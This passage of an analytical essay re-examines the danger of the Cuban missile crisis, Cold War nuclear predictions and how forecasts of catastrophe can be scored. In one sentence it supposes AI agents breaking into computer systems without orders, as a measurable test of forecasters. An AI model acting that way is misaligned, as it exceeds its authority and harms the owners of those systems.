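The recordings contradict *Thirteen Days* on who argued for what. The memoir shows Robert Kennedy leading the doves, which a review in The New York Review of Books said would surprise many readers, but on the tapes he often sounds like a hawk. On the first day he wondered aloud whether the United States could find a pretext for invading Cuba, and mentioned the *Maine*, the American warship whose sinking had helped start the war with Spain in 1898. President Kennedy was the more consistent dove. According to the National Security Archive, the 27 October transcript and Rusk's disclosure together showed that he was looking for any trade that would avoid war.

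The transcripts are reassuring about Kennedy but worrying about his advisers. On 27 October most of them opposed a public trade of the American missiles in Turkey. That day a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, killing the pilot. The ExComm had agreed in advance to answer such an attack by bombing a missile site, but Kennedy held back. Anyone who thinks another president would have followed the majority will think the crisis was more dangerous after reading the transcripts.

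The tapes have gaps. No tape exists of the small meeting at which Kennedy and a few advisers decided what his brother would tell Dobrynin. Kennedy also knew he was recording, while nearly everyone else did not.

### A hundred small warheads

When American planners were preparing to invade Cuba, there were about 42,000 Soviet troops on the island, though the planners thought there were about 10,000. The troops had tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the Soviet deployment, disclosed this at a conference in Havana in January 1992. He mentioned nine warheads for short-range rockets and said the local commander had authority to use them against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow.

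Historians later found that there were nearly a hundred tactical warheads, far more than first thought, most of them for cruise missiles, and that the commander had much less authority to use them. Moscow had considered letting him use them on his own judgement, but on 22 October it told him not to, and on 27 October it repeated the ban. Still, no lock or code would have prevented his officers from firing them. In 2008 the journalist Michael Dobbs reported that on the night of 26 October Soviet troops had moved cruise missiles with nuclear warheads to within about 15 miles of the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

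This makes an invasion look far more dangerous than Kennedy's advisers knew, whereas the missile trade makes an invasion look less likely. Suppose someone who knew only the early story put the chance of an invasion at 30% and the chance that an invasion would lead to nuclear use at 5%. Multiplying the two gives a 1.5% risk of nuclear use through an invasion. If the later disclosures led her to change the figures to 5% and 30%, the risk would still be 1.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how startling new facts about the crisis can leave an estimate of the overall risk unchanged.

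The warheads also kept the crisis going behind the scenes for some weeks after its famous thirteen days, as Bernstein points out in the Arms Control Association article. Khrushchev had meant to leave the tactical weapons with the Cubans, and his envoy in Havana, Anastas Mikoyan, decided only in late November that they had to go back to the Soviet Union.

### What happened on submarine B-59?

The Soviet Union also sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American ships and aircraft pursued one of them, B-59, and dropped small practice depth charges to signal it to surface. The Americans didn't know about the torpedo, but Kennedy had worried about a clash with submarines anyway. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) quotes his brother's recollection that Kennedy was most worried in the minutes after McNamara told him about the depth charges.

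The National Interest's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Could Have Ended Very Differently* (2018) tells the popular version, in which the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed that war had begun and ordered his crew to arm the torpedo and prepare it for firing. The political officer agreed, and their two votes would normally have been enough to launch it, but Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be on board and refused.

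The main witness for this story was less definite about the refusal. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit on B-59, told the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi that the captain, Savitsky, ordered an officer to get the torpedo ready while the submarine was still under water, and shouted that they would sink the Americans. In the account Mozgovoi printed in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, "Savitsky was able to rein in his wrath", and he decided to surface after consulting both Arkhipov and the political officer. Orlov did not describe a vote that one man blocked.

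Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine and was not on B-59, gave another version to the National Security Archive's researcher Svetlana Savranskaya in 2012 (National Security Archive, 2022). In his account, B-59 had already surfaced when American aircraft blinded Savitsky with searchlights and fired past the boat. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still above, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

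Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, at a 1997 conference in Moscow. He described the searchlights and gunfire, and said that a commander could have dived by instinct and concluded that he was at war. He never said that Savitsky gave the order, or that he himself stopped it. He had reasons to say less than he knew, because he disliked the publicity and saw it as part of a plot to defame the Soviet armed forces. Peace News, a campaigning paper that has re-examined the version it printed in 2012, says that three officers from the boat agreed that Savitsky gave the order while submerged. According to the Archive, which calls Orlov's depiction of the order controversial, none of the three witnessed the exchange in the conning tower.

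There is fairly good evidence that a frightened Soviet submarine captain called for his nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis, but poor evidence that one man's vote stopped him. The submarine commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted for Moscow in December 1962. It first became public in a Russian newspaper in 1995 and was widely known abroad only after a conference in Havana in 2002. The incident makes the crisis look more dangerous because it adds a route to nuclear use that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev controlled. Even if no one had stopped the captain, the crew would still have had to load and fire the torpedo, and Kennedy would have had to decide how to respond to the loss of American ships at sea.

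### One in three, or one in a hundred?

Sorensen, a loyal aide to Kennedy, reported in 1965 that Kennedy had later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. People quote this more than any other estimate of danger in the Cold War, but its attribution has changed. The Harvard Gazette (2007) presents Kennedy's impression as a scholarly finding, giving the same range as the odds that historians assign to the crisis.

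Some of Kennedy's advisers thought the danger was much smaller. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, wrote in 1988 that the risk of escalation to nuclear war might have been as large as one in a hundred, which he still considered far too high. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled in 1982 that he had never heard a colleague express fear of nuclear escalation. McNamara, by contrast, remembered wondering on 27 October whether he would live to see another Saturday.

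Kennedy was estimating the chance of war, and Bundy the chance of nuclear war. Their figures are consistent if a war over Cuba had only a 2 or 3% chance of becoming nuclear. That is hard to believe now that we know about the tactical warheads, but Bundy wrote four years before Gribkov disclosed them.

Each man also had some personal reason to see the risk as he did. A greater danger makes Kennedy's success more impressive. Taylor's support for an air strike looks better if the Soviets were never likely to escalate.

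### Which past did Kennedy's advisers have in mind?

Robert Kennedy objected on moral grounds to a surprise air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, comparing it to Pearl Harbor. He said his brother was not going to be "the Tojo of the 1960s", after Japan's prime minister in 1941, and a participant quoted in The New York Review of Books recalled that this moved even General Taylor. Acheson thought the analogy was false. He argued that the president had publicly warned the Soviets not to put such missiles in Cuba, 90 miles from Florida, whereas Japan had struck without warning thousands of miles from home.

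The memory of Munich, by contrast, encouraged a harder line. On 19 October General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told Kennedy that a blockade would be almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler. Three days later, Kennedy said in his television address that the 1930s had taught a clear lesson about unchecked aggression. The magazine attack on Stevenson used the same comparison, quoting an unnamed official who said that Stevenson "wanted a Munich", although the trade he had proposed was very like the one Kennedy had just made.

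President Kennedy's own favourite comparison was August 1914. He had read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's new history of how the First World War began, and concluded that governments could stumble into a war that none of them wanted. According to *Thirteen Days*, he said he didn't want anyone to write a comparable book called *The Missiles of October*. The comparison favours delaying and leaving the other side a way out, and Kennedy did roughly that. But many historians would now dispute this account of 1914. In 1961 the German historian Fritz Fischer had argued that Germany's leaders went to war deliberately. If Fischer was right, the history Kennedy relied on was mistaken, even though the advice he took from it was good.

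### Why the record is uneven

Governments hide embarrassing facts whether they are alarming or reassuring, so secrecy doesn't always make the past look safer. Soviet officers hid the incident on B-59, which would have alarmed people, while American officials hid a compromise that would have reassured them about Kennedy. Secrecy can also outlast its purpose. Unredacted (2012) reported that Pentagon reviewers were still censoring references to the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which general histories already covered.

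Most accounts of the crisis focus on American decisions because American archives are more open than Russian ones. Historians can follow the ExComm almost sentence by sentence, but for the Soviet leadership they rely mainly on short notes and later testimony. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked from those notes in the 1990s, found that by 25 October Khrushchev was telling his colleagues they might have to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. If so, the two sides were closer to a settlement on the crisis's worst day than either of them knew. Other Soviet files could make the crisis look more or less dangerous, and Russia has yet to declassify its documents on the submarine operation.

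Storytellers prefer a single hero, and in the 1960s the hero of the Cuban missile crisis was Kennedy. *Thirteen Days*, a Hollywood film of 2000, gave the leading role to a White House aide who had played only a small part in the crisis. After the Havana conference of 2002, Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, told reporters that Arkhipov had saved the world. The story of Petrov's false alarm also has a single hero.

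When a crisis is remembered through a hero, the outcome seems to have depended on one person, and disaster seems certain without him. The story leaves out less dramatic things that helped, such as the second officer Savitsky consulted and the blocked stairway that gave Arkhipov time. It can also persuade people that the right person will always turn up. In both cases, people learn little from it about how often such incidents end badly.

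### Hindsight bias

People who know how an event turned out tend to think the outcome was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 using a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. In one of his experiments, 100 students read a short account of the background. Fischhoff told one group nothing about the ending. He told each of the other four groups a different ending, and most of these endings were false. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the background.

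| Ending | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told this ending had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Some of this increase could be reasonable. If you learn that the Gurkhas won, you might infer that they had advantages the account left out, just as 42 years without nuclear war are some evidence that the annual risk was low. Fischhoff therefore ran a second experiment, telling students the ending and asking them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave the reported ending a higher probability than students who didn't know it, and the bias is this failure to recover one's earlier uncertainty.

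Later researchers have found the effect many times, but it is usually modest. A 2004 review of 95 studies put the average at about four tenths of a standard deviation. The effect implies that people who know the Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully will probably exaggerate how likely peace looked on 27 October. It doesn't show that they are wrong to think the crisis was less dangerous than Kennedy believed.

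### Six ways for the crisis to go wrong

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) studied professional observers of world politics. Those who believed most firmly in a general law of international politics, and who disliked leaving questions open, were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. A close call in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, is hard to reconcile with a firm belief that nuclear deterrence works.

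In an experiment on the Cuban missile crisis, experts went through the crisis day by day. They answered separate questions about how likely some kind of peaceful ending had been at each point and how likely all the more violent endings had been, taken together. The two answers should add up to 100%, because the crisis had to end one way or the other.

When the experts judged the violent endings as a single group, their estimates for peace and violence added up to only slightly more than 100%. Other experts divided the violent endings into six kinds, which differed in where the fighting took place, how many people died and whether anyone used nuclear weapons, and estimated the chance of each separately. Their estimates for peace and the six kinds of violence added up to well over 100%. For example, if an expert gives peace a 75% chance and each of the six kinds of violence a 10% chance, the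 total is 135%.

Thinking about alternatives in detail corrects hindsight bias but can overcorrect it. Tetlock and Lebow found that experts who put more effort into exploring what might have happened were more likely to give too much probability to too many scenarios. They recommend asking the question both ways and adjusting the answers until they agree. The probability totals alone can't show whether an expert has overrated peace or war.

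A long list of near misses has much the same effect as dividing the violent endings into six. It may partly explain why people assign chances of war to individual incidents that together make the Cold War's outcome look almost impossible. A vivid description of a single scenario can have the same effect. *One Step from Nuclear War* (Sherwin, 2012) begins with an imagined history of the "Cuban Missile War", in which more than 200 million North Americans died. The United States and Canada had only about 205 million inhabitants in 1962, so almost nobody would have been left. The Soviet Union probably couldn't have killed that many people with its few dozen intercontinental missiles and modest bomber force.

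### When does a near miss calm people?

People often see near misses as successes, although in the luck argument they count as warnings. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and people working for NASA to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission. In every version of the story, he cut the same corners under time pressure, but the mission either went well, survived a serious problem by chance, or failed. Participants rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success, and significantly lower after the failure.

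In another study, people directed a simulated Mars rover. A severe storm was almost certain, and had a 40% chance of causing catastrophic wheel failure. The researchers later reported in *Harvard Business Review* that three quarters of those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive on, compared with 13% of those without this information.

Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew of the rover's earlier escapes felt safer without necessarily believing that a failure was less likely. They tested whether people drove on because past survival reasonably suggested a sturdy rover, and found that this explanation didn't fit well. Feeling safer in this way is a different mistake from misjudging the odds, so correcting people's estimates may not cure it.

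Near misses can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret them. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) asked people to make decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. The participants ranged from people with no special knowledge to experts. Those who saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not occur took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

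Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes "resilient" from "vulnerable" near misses by whether the account draws attention to the harm that nearly occurred. "The warning system produced a false alarm and officers identified it" is a resilient description, while "a faulty chip nearly sent the president to his bunker" is a vulnerable description of the same event, and both may be accurate.

AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, calls the research "unequivocal" that near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them. That is too strong. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) had 160 people play for real money on an 18-field roulette wheel, where one field brought a large loss that players could insure against. A spin that stopped next to the losing field made no significant difference to what players privately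 said the insurance was worth to them. But when they traded insurance with each other, buyers offered roughly a tenth more after such a spin, so they had become more cautious.

Heinrich and colleagues point out that the earlier studies used imagined situations in which nobody stood to lose money. But their game is an odd model of nuclear danger, because the players could see the exact odds on the wheel. They could learn nothing about the risk from a near miss, whereas a nuclear false alarm may reveal a fault nobody had suspected.

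Field evidence is mixed too. *Close encounters* cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolinians who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which struck North Carolina instead. The unnecessary evacuation only slightly influenced whether they left for Hurricane Fran later that summer.

Tinsley (2023), in *Lessons learned in blood*, asks why people so often fail to use near misses to prevent disasters. Tinsley notes that many if not most man-made disasters follow near misses. That is a good reason to investigate near misses, but it doesn't show how often they lead to disasters. Investigators who work backward from a disaster will find the warnings that preceded it, but will not see similar incidents that no disaster followed.

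### Can experiments explain public memory?

Concealment explains the early, comforting story of the missile crisis better than do experiments on how people mistake near disasters for successes. Readers in 1965 knew nothing about the torpedo or the tactical warheads, and Kennedy's aides had hidden the trade from them, so even a perfectly unbiased reader would have been misled.

The experiments are more useful for understanding what people do with the facts once they have them. Tinsley and colleagues' distinction fits the later popular story, which presents B-59 as a catastrophe that almost happened and draws an alarming lesson. It would fit a calming story equally well, because it predicts a different reaction to each way of telling the event. It can't explain why one version becomes popular. Journalists, film-makers and campaigners choose what to emphasize, and laboratory studies of individuals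 reveal little about those choices.

People also choose what to remember with present needs in mind. Kornbluh's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) returned to the Cuban missile crisis when President Putin was threatening to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Someone who remembers Kennedy's firmness would see the crisis as a reason to stand up to such a threat, while someone who remembers the missile trade would see it as a reason to look for a concession to offer in private.

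Public opinion after 1962 provides a rough test of whether people treat near misses as successes. If they do, their fear should have fallen after the crisis, and it did. The historian Paul Boyer reported that 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959 and 16% did in 1964. But in 1963 the superpowers had set up the hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests above ground, so the public may have felt safer partly because the risk had fallen a little. Civil rights was also competing for attention. The two governments, by contrast, reacted to the same crisis by taking precautions, as people do after a vulnerable near miss.

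Hindsight bias also requires people to know what happened. At a Harvard event in 2007, the political scientist Graham Allison said that the day before, he had met a student who wasn't sure whether the missile crisis came before or after the Second World War.

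## Were the Cold War's warnings of doom wrong, and does that discredit today's?

Many of the Cold War's warnings of doom now look foolish, and the political scientist John Mueller has collected them for decades. In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2010) hoped to reassure readers by showing how often experts had wrongly predicted nuclear disaster. The first premise of the failed-warnings argument, that prominent people predicted disaster, is easy to establish.

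### Mueller's list

In 1945 the American diplomat Joseph Grew called a future war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". A director of the CIA said that nuclear war would become "almost inevitable" once China had the bomb, which it tested in 1964. Stigler's (2011) review of the book *Atomic Obsession* picked out two more predictions. The strategist Herman Kahn was sure that Japan would have a nuclear arsenal by 1980. In 2003 John Negroponte, the American ambassador to the United Nations, saw a "high probability" that al-Qaeda would attempt a nuclear attack on the United States within two years.

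In his September 2026 essay, Mueller extended the list in both directions. It now runs from a British prime minister's expectation that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, through fears of Japan, China and terrorism, to fears of AI.

Mueller doesn't think luck explains why the warnings didn't come true. In his view the Soviet Union never wanted a major war, and both superpowers vastly preferred peace, much as the United States and Canada do. In a 2018 Cato Institute article, *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, he wrote, "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated." But the danger may have been real, and people may have reduced it. Avoiding war also may not have taken extraordinary luck, since even a 5% annual risk would have left a 12% chance of getting through the Cold War without one.

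The list also mixes people who wanted opposite things. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that deterrence was fragile and wanted American forces that could survive a first strike, while the writer Jonathan Schell wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Mueller's most serious charge against alarmism is the harm it has done: the United States spent between 5.5 and 10 trillion dollars on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and fear of an Iraqi bomb led to a war that killed more people than the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. That is a good reason to be suspicious of people who exaggerate an enemy's strength, but it doesn't apply to Schell's readers, who weren't asking for more missiles.

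### What did Morgenthau and Schell predict?

Mueller's favourite example is Hans Morgenthau, one of the most influential scholars of international relations, who said in 1979 that the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war" and that nothing could prevent it. In the 2026 essay, Mueller calls Morgenthau "far from unusual" in saying this, but in *Atomic Obsession* he had written that such statements were "comparatively unusual at that time".

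Morgenthau predicted nuclear war in private. In *2011 Prospects for Humanity*, Boyle describes visiting his old teacher, who had a serious heart problem, at home in Manhattan on 10 November 1979. When Boyle asked about the future of international relations, Morgenthau said that he was extremely pessimistic, that he didn't expect to live to see the war, and that he was afraid Boyle might. Morgenthau died eight months later. Boyle lived until 2025 without seeing such a war, so the forecast failed even with his lifetime as the deadline.

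Morgenthau had been less absolute in public. In a May 1978 lecture, which Boyle summarises in *International Law as a Basis for Conducting American Foreign Policy*, he said that power politics would eventually lead to a suicidal third world war and that the only alternative was a world government. Nearly half a century later, neither the war nor a world government has come about.

Schell's 1982 bestseller is harder to classify. Mueller quotes him as saying people would soon either sink into "the final coma" or "cleanse the earth of nuclear weapons". They did neither, but Schell's main mistake was being too hopeful, since he expected them to choose disarmament ("as I trust and believe").

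Schell's case for acting didn't depend on that forecast. In *The fate of the Earth* (1982), he accepted that the risk of extinction might be only "fractional", but argued that the stake was infinite and that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", so people should act as though they knew that a nuclear war would end the species. No number of peaceful years could refute this argument. But if any chance of extinction is infinitely bad, a chance of one in ten is no worse than one in a trillion, and the argument gives no basis for choosing between two policies that each leave some risk.

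Critics could also question how a nuclear war was supposed to kill everyone, without waiting to see whether one happened. In *The fate of extinction arguments*, Martin argued in 1983 that Schell's case for a significant possibility of extinction did not stand up to examination.

### Which warnings did events refute?

An outcome refutes a warning only if the warning implied that the outcome was impossible or very unlikely. Most of the warnings below come from Mueller's book and his 2018 article. Humphry (1982) quoted the last one in a lecture on the arms race.

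| Warning | What would show it was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grew, 1945: war with the Soviet Union is certain | The Soviet Union ends without such a war | Wrong |
| Bertrand Russell, 1951: by 2000 human life will end, civilisation will collapse or one government will rule the world | None of these by 2000 | Wrong, though he allowed for something "quite unforeseeable" |
| John F. Kennedy, 1960: there may be 10, 15 or 20 countries with a nuclear capacity by 1964 | Far fewer than ten | Wrong: five had tested a bomb |
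| The novelist C. P. Snow, 1960: a nuclear bomb will go off within ten years if the arms race continues and accelerates | Such an arms race, but no explosion | Wrong |
| Kahn, around 1960: there will be a cataclysm before 2000 unless people think more seriously about strategy | Too little serious thought, but no cataclysm | Nobody can tell |
| An unnamed scientist, 1974: a nuclear explosion will kill many people every four or five years | A long period without one | Almost certainly wrong |
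| Lord Mountbatten, 1979: the world is on the brink of "the final abyss" | Nothing, because he gave no date or probability | Nobody can tell |

Mueller's 2018 article leaves out Snow's condition. The forecast was wrong even with that condition, because the arms race did accelerate. The two superpowers had about 20,000 warheads in 1960 and nearly 38,000 in 1970. Kahn's condition makes his warning untestable, since nobody can say how much serious thought would have been enough.

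The scientist of 1974 gave a rate and didn't claim certainty about any particular year, but the record is still strong evidence against his estimate. If such explosions happened at random about once every five years, the chance of seeing none in the 52 years since would be about 1 in 33,000.

A claim that a single event carries a small risk is much harder to refute. Wohlstetter wrote in the late 1950s of a "world of persistent danger". At the end of the Cold War he said the likelihood of a third world war had been "never very large", and Mueller remarks drily that Wohlstetter had apparently neglected to say so at the time. The complaint is fair, and people who give warnings can meet it by stating a probability and a date, as Evan Hubinger did with his 10% warning about AI.

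Several of the failed predictions Mueller cites are the same prediction. Grew, Morgenthau and the historian Arnold Toynbee all expected a third world war. The war never came, which counts against all three, but this is only one test of whether to trust alarmed experts. Predictions about nuclear terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons are separate tests, and the alarmists did badly on those too.

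### How to score a 10% warning

Mueller notices that people who warn about AI are more careful than Morgenthau was. He complains that if everyone is still here in ten years, they will be able to say they were "90 percent right". One safe decade would indeed be weak evidence about the risk. Someone who starts out thinking the risk over the decade is equally likely to be 10% or 1% should still give the 10% figure a probability of about 48% after the decade passes safely.

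But a forecaster who makes many such forecasts can be scored. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, penalizes each forecast by the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 10% forecast gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Morgenthau's forecast, which he stated as a certainty, gets a penalty of 1 if the event doesn't happen.

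Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters, such as a coup in one country and a bank collapse in another. A calmer forecaster gives each 1%.

| Disasters that happen | Total penalty at 10% each | Total penalty at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 1.97 |
| 3 | 2.90 | 2.95 |
| 5 | 4.50 | 4.91 |

The calmer forecaster wins if two or fewer of the 50 disasters happen, and the more worried one wins if three or more do. If none happens, the worried forecaster can't claim to have been 90% right, because if 10% had been correct each time, there would have been only a 0.5% chance of avoiding all 50.

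We can't score extinction forecasts this way, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to do the scoring. Someone who warns of extinction can therefore never outscore someone who calls it impossible. But we can score the same people on smaller events that their reasoning also predicts, such as how often AI agents break into computer systems without orders. A good record on those would be some reason to listen to them about extinction, though not a strong one, because extinction might depend on things that the smaller events don't test.

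Reassuring forecasts need the same scrutiny. According to DeGroot, in *Dismissing Doomsday*, Mueller divides an act of nuclear terrorism into 20 tasks and gives the terrorists an even chance at each, so their overall chance of success is less than one in a million. The absence of such an attack is consistent with that figure, but also with one in a thousand. Multiplying the chances assumes that success at one task doesn't make success at the next more likely. If a group that completed the first ten tasks at even odds then had a 90% chance at each of the others, its overall chance would be about 1 in 2,900. DeGroot admired Mueller's book but thought that it attacked one obsession with another and overstated its case.

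### Does alarm follow danger?

The magazine counts Mueller cites are better evidence against alarm than his list of quotations. An index of American magazines listed more than 400 articles a year on nuclear subjects from 1961 to 1963. The average fell to 71 a year between 1972 and 1978, then the number jumped to 665 in 1983. Yet the superpowers greatly enlarged their missile forces while coverage was low. Mueller concludes that fear followed political tension and had little to do with the size of the arsenals.

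That may have been sensible. In *Notes on 'Atomic Obsession' (2009)*, Luke Muehlhauser, who read the book for lessons about governing AI, points out that a war could have killed millions quickly in any year after about 1949, and that its probability depended largely on tension.

In a chapter for the Cato Institute, the historian Francis Gavin calls the record of nuclear prediction "abysmal". By 1947 many people thought a nuclear world war was almost inevitable. Later they feared that dozens of irresponsible countries would get the bomb, and then that terrorists would. Gavin thinks anyone alarmed by Iraq, Iran or North Korea should remember Mao's China, which had fought American troops in Korea and whose leader talked about winning a nuclear war. China got the bomb, built few nuclear weapons and soon became an informal ally of the United States.

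But Gavin admits that nobody really knows why the Cold War never became a thermonuclear war, and he says declassified documents show its crises were often more dangerous than people had thought. In *Article Review 1*, a review of an earlier article by Gavin, Mueller (2010) objected to this emphasis on danger and called the Cold War closer to farce. As evidence he retold a story from Dean Rusk, the secretary of state. Khrushchev asked Rusk why he should believe that Americans would fight a nuclear war over Berlin, and Rusk told him to consider that Americans might be fools. They glared at each other, then Khrushchev changed the subject and gave Rusk three gold watches for his children.

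Rusk's answer could work only if Khrushchev thought a war that no sensible person wanted might still happen.

If experts are as alarmed when danger is low as when it is high, their alarm is evidence of neither danger nor safety, just as a smoke detector that goes off at random doesn't show whether the house is on fire. At most, Mueller and Gavin have shown that people should pay less attention to how worried experts are and more to their reasons.

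### Did the warnings help to prevent a war?

One reply to Mueller is that the predictions failed because people listened to them. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how leaders learn from history, reviewed *Atomic Obsession* in 2009 under the title *Or: how I learned to stop worrying*. He asked whether policymakers deserved credit for the peace or whether it had come from the general course of history. Mueller believed the latter, and Jervis suggested a critic might sum up Mueller's view as "What, me worry?", the motto of *Mad* magazine's mascot.

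Jervis and Mueller had argued about this before. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Jervis agreed with Mueller that the Soviet Union was basically satisfied with what it had. But he argued that satisfied countries have gone to war before, because the steps one takes for its own security can threaten another. Without nuclear weapons, leaders can also hope for a quick victory with few losses, like Germany's in 1940, or stop a war before the damage is too great, whereas a nuclear war could destroy both sides within hours.

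Jervis also cited research by Alexander George and Richard Smoke on leaders who challenged an opponent's deterrent. Nearly all had believed they could calculate and control the risks. Warnings that a war could escape everyone's control contradict that belief. Mueller thinks the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to keep the peace, but Muehlhauser finds him too confident, since the memory of the First hadn't prevented the Second.

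Even if fear kept the peace, leaders could have learned that fear from photographs of Hiroshima rather than from warnings. To give a warning some of the credit, we need evidence that it reached someone with power, changed what that person did, and so made disaster less likely. In October 1983 President Reagan saw *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". The warning had reached him, but the next month his government began deploying new missiles in Europe as planned. Mueller says the mass protests of those years changed neither NATO's decision to deploy the missiles nor Reagan's determination to carry it out.

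There is more evidence that warnings slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Gavin's chapter describes how, before China's test in October 1964, most American officials thought they could do little about the spread. Some, including Rusk, suggested giving the bomb to friendly countries such as India and Japan. President Johnson then appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former defence official, which studied what a world with many nuclear powers would be like and recommended making prevention a much higher priority. Johnson accepted the recommendation, and this laid the groundwork for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

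Mueller would answer that the weapons are expensive and nearly useless, so most countries never wanted them. Researchers can partly test his claim by comparing countries that came under American pressure, such as Taiwan and South Korea, with countries that didn't. But the new policy can't explain why Kennedy's forecast of up to 20 nuclear countries failed, because the forecast was for 1964, before the policy began.

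Mueller partly accepts this reply, writing in the Cato Institute article that a healthy appreciation of nuclear dangers led to better practices in strategy and safety. In the Cato Institute's *Calming Nuclear Jitters*, an otherwise admiring reviewer noted that Mueller had elsewhere treated ideas as a primary cause of events. The reviewer therefore found it curious that he said nuclear weapons had profoundly influenced people's ideas but had hardly affected what happened.

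The claim that warnings prevented a war becomes unfalsifiable if its supporters treat a war as proof that the warning was right and peace as proof that it worked. They can avoid this by saying beforehand what will happen if people ignore the warning. For example, experts warned that computers would fail in 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Countries that did little to prepare had few serious problems, which suggests that the experts had exaggerated. In 1974 chemists warned that certain industrial gases would destroy the ozone layer. Governments restricted those gases from 1987, and the layer began to recover, much as the theory predicted.

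Nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone if everyone had been complacent. This is a problem for Mueller as well. He points out that the absence of war doesn't prove that deterrence worked, but by the same reasoning it doesn't prove that there was nothing to deter.

### Is the list of failures selective?

Mueller looked for warnings that had failed, but to find out how reliable warnings are, he would also have to count those that came true and the disasters that nobody predicted. In 1887, for example, Friedrich Engels predicted a world war in which eight to ten million soldiers would slaughter each other, which is close to the number of soldiers who died in the First World War. The British prime minister on Mueller's list was also half right, because the next war did come and killed tens of millions, though European civilisation recovered.

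The CSIS essay on AI and rumours of doom includes a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people in its list of panics that proved wrong. It puts Covid-19's death toll at 7 million over three years, but the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in the first two years alone. Anyone who had prepared for the predicted pandemic would have benefited. The essay treats nuclear war as the one technological danger that did threaten humanity's existence. Its author and Mueller both dismiss today's warnings about AI, but they disagree about whether the Cold War's warnings were false.

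Some of the selection works against Mueller, because he can only show that a warning failed if it was specific enough to check. The reviewer of his work for the Cato Institute thinks that most analysts are careful to avoid being that specific. If so, there may have been many more bad warnings than Mueller can list. Extinction is a special case, because anyone alive to compile a list of extinction warnings will find only warnings that did not come true.

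Experts also missed real dangers. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was two and a half times as powerful as its designers predicted, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists first described nuclear winter in 1982 and 1983, nearly four decades after Hiroshima.

Forecasts of safety also have a mixed record. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie thought that stable deterrence was possible, and he has been right so far. But on 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies advised that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba that could strike the United States. An American spy plane photographed launch sites for such missiles there 25 days later.

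## How do estimates of today's nuclear danger use the Cold War record?

Few people who predicted nuclear war or peace during the Cold War showed how they reached their answers. Since 2008, several researchers have published estimates of nuclear risk and shown how they calculated them, so readers can see what each estimate takes from the Cold War and how a different choice would change the result.

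### Hellman's chain of probabilities

Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman compared 66 years of deterrence without nuclear war to 66 coin tosses that all landed tails, which makes it hard to estimate the chance of heads. To learn more from the same period, he split the path to nuclear war into steps, some of which have happened.

In his 2008 model, some event starts trouble between the United States and Russia, the trouble grows into a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, somebody uses a nuclear weapon, and a full-scale nuclear war follows. The annual risk is the yearly rate of starting events multiplied by the chance of each later step:

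0.06 × 0.33 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005, or 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

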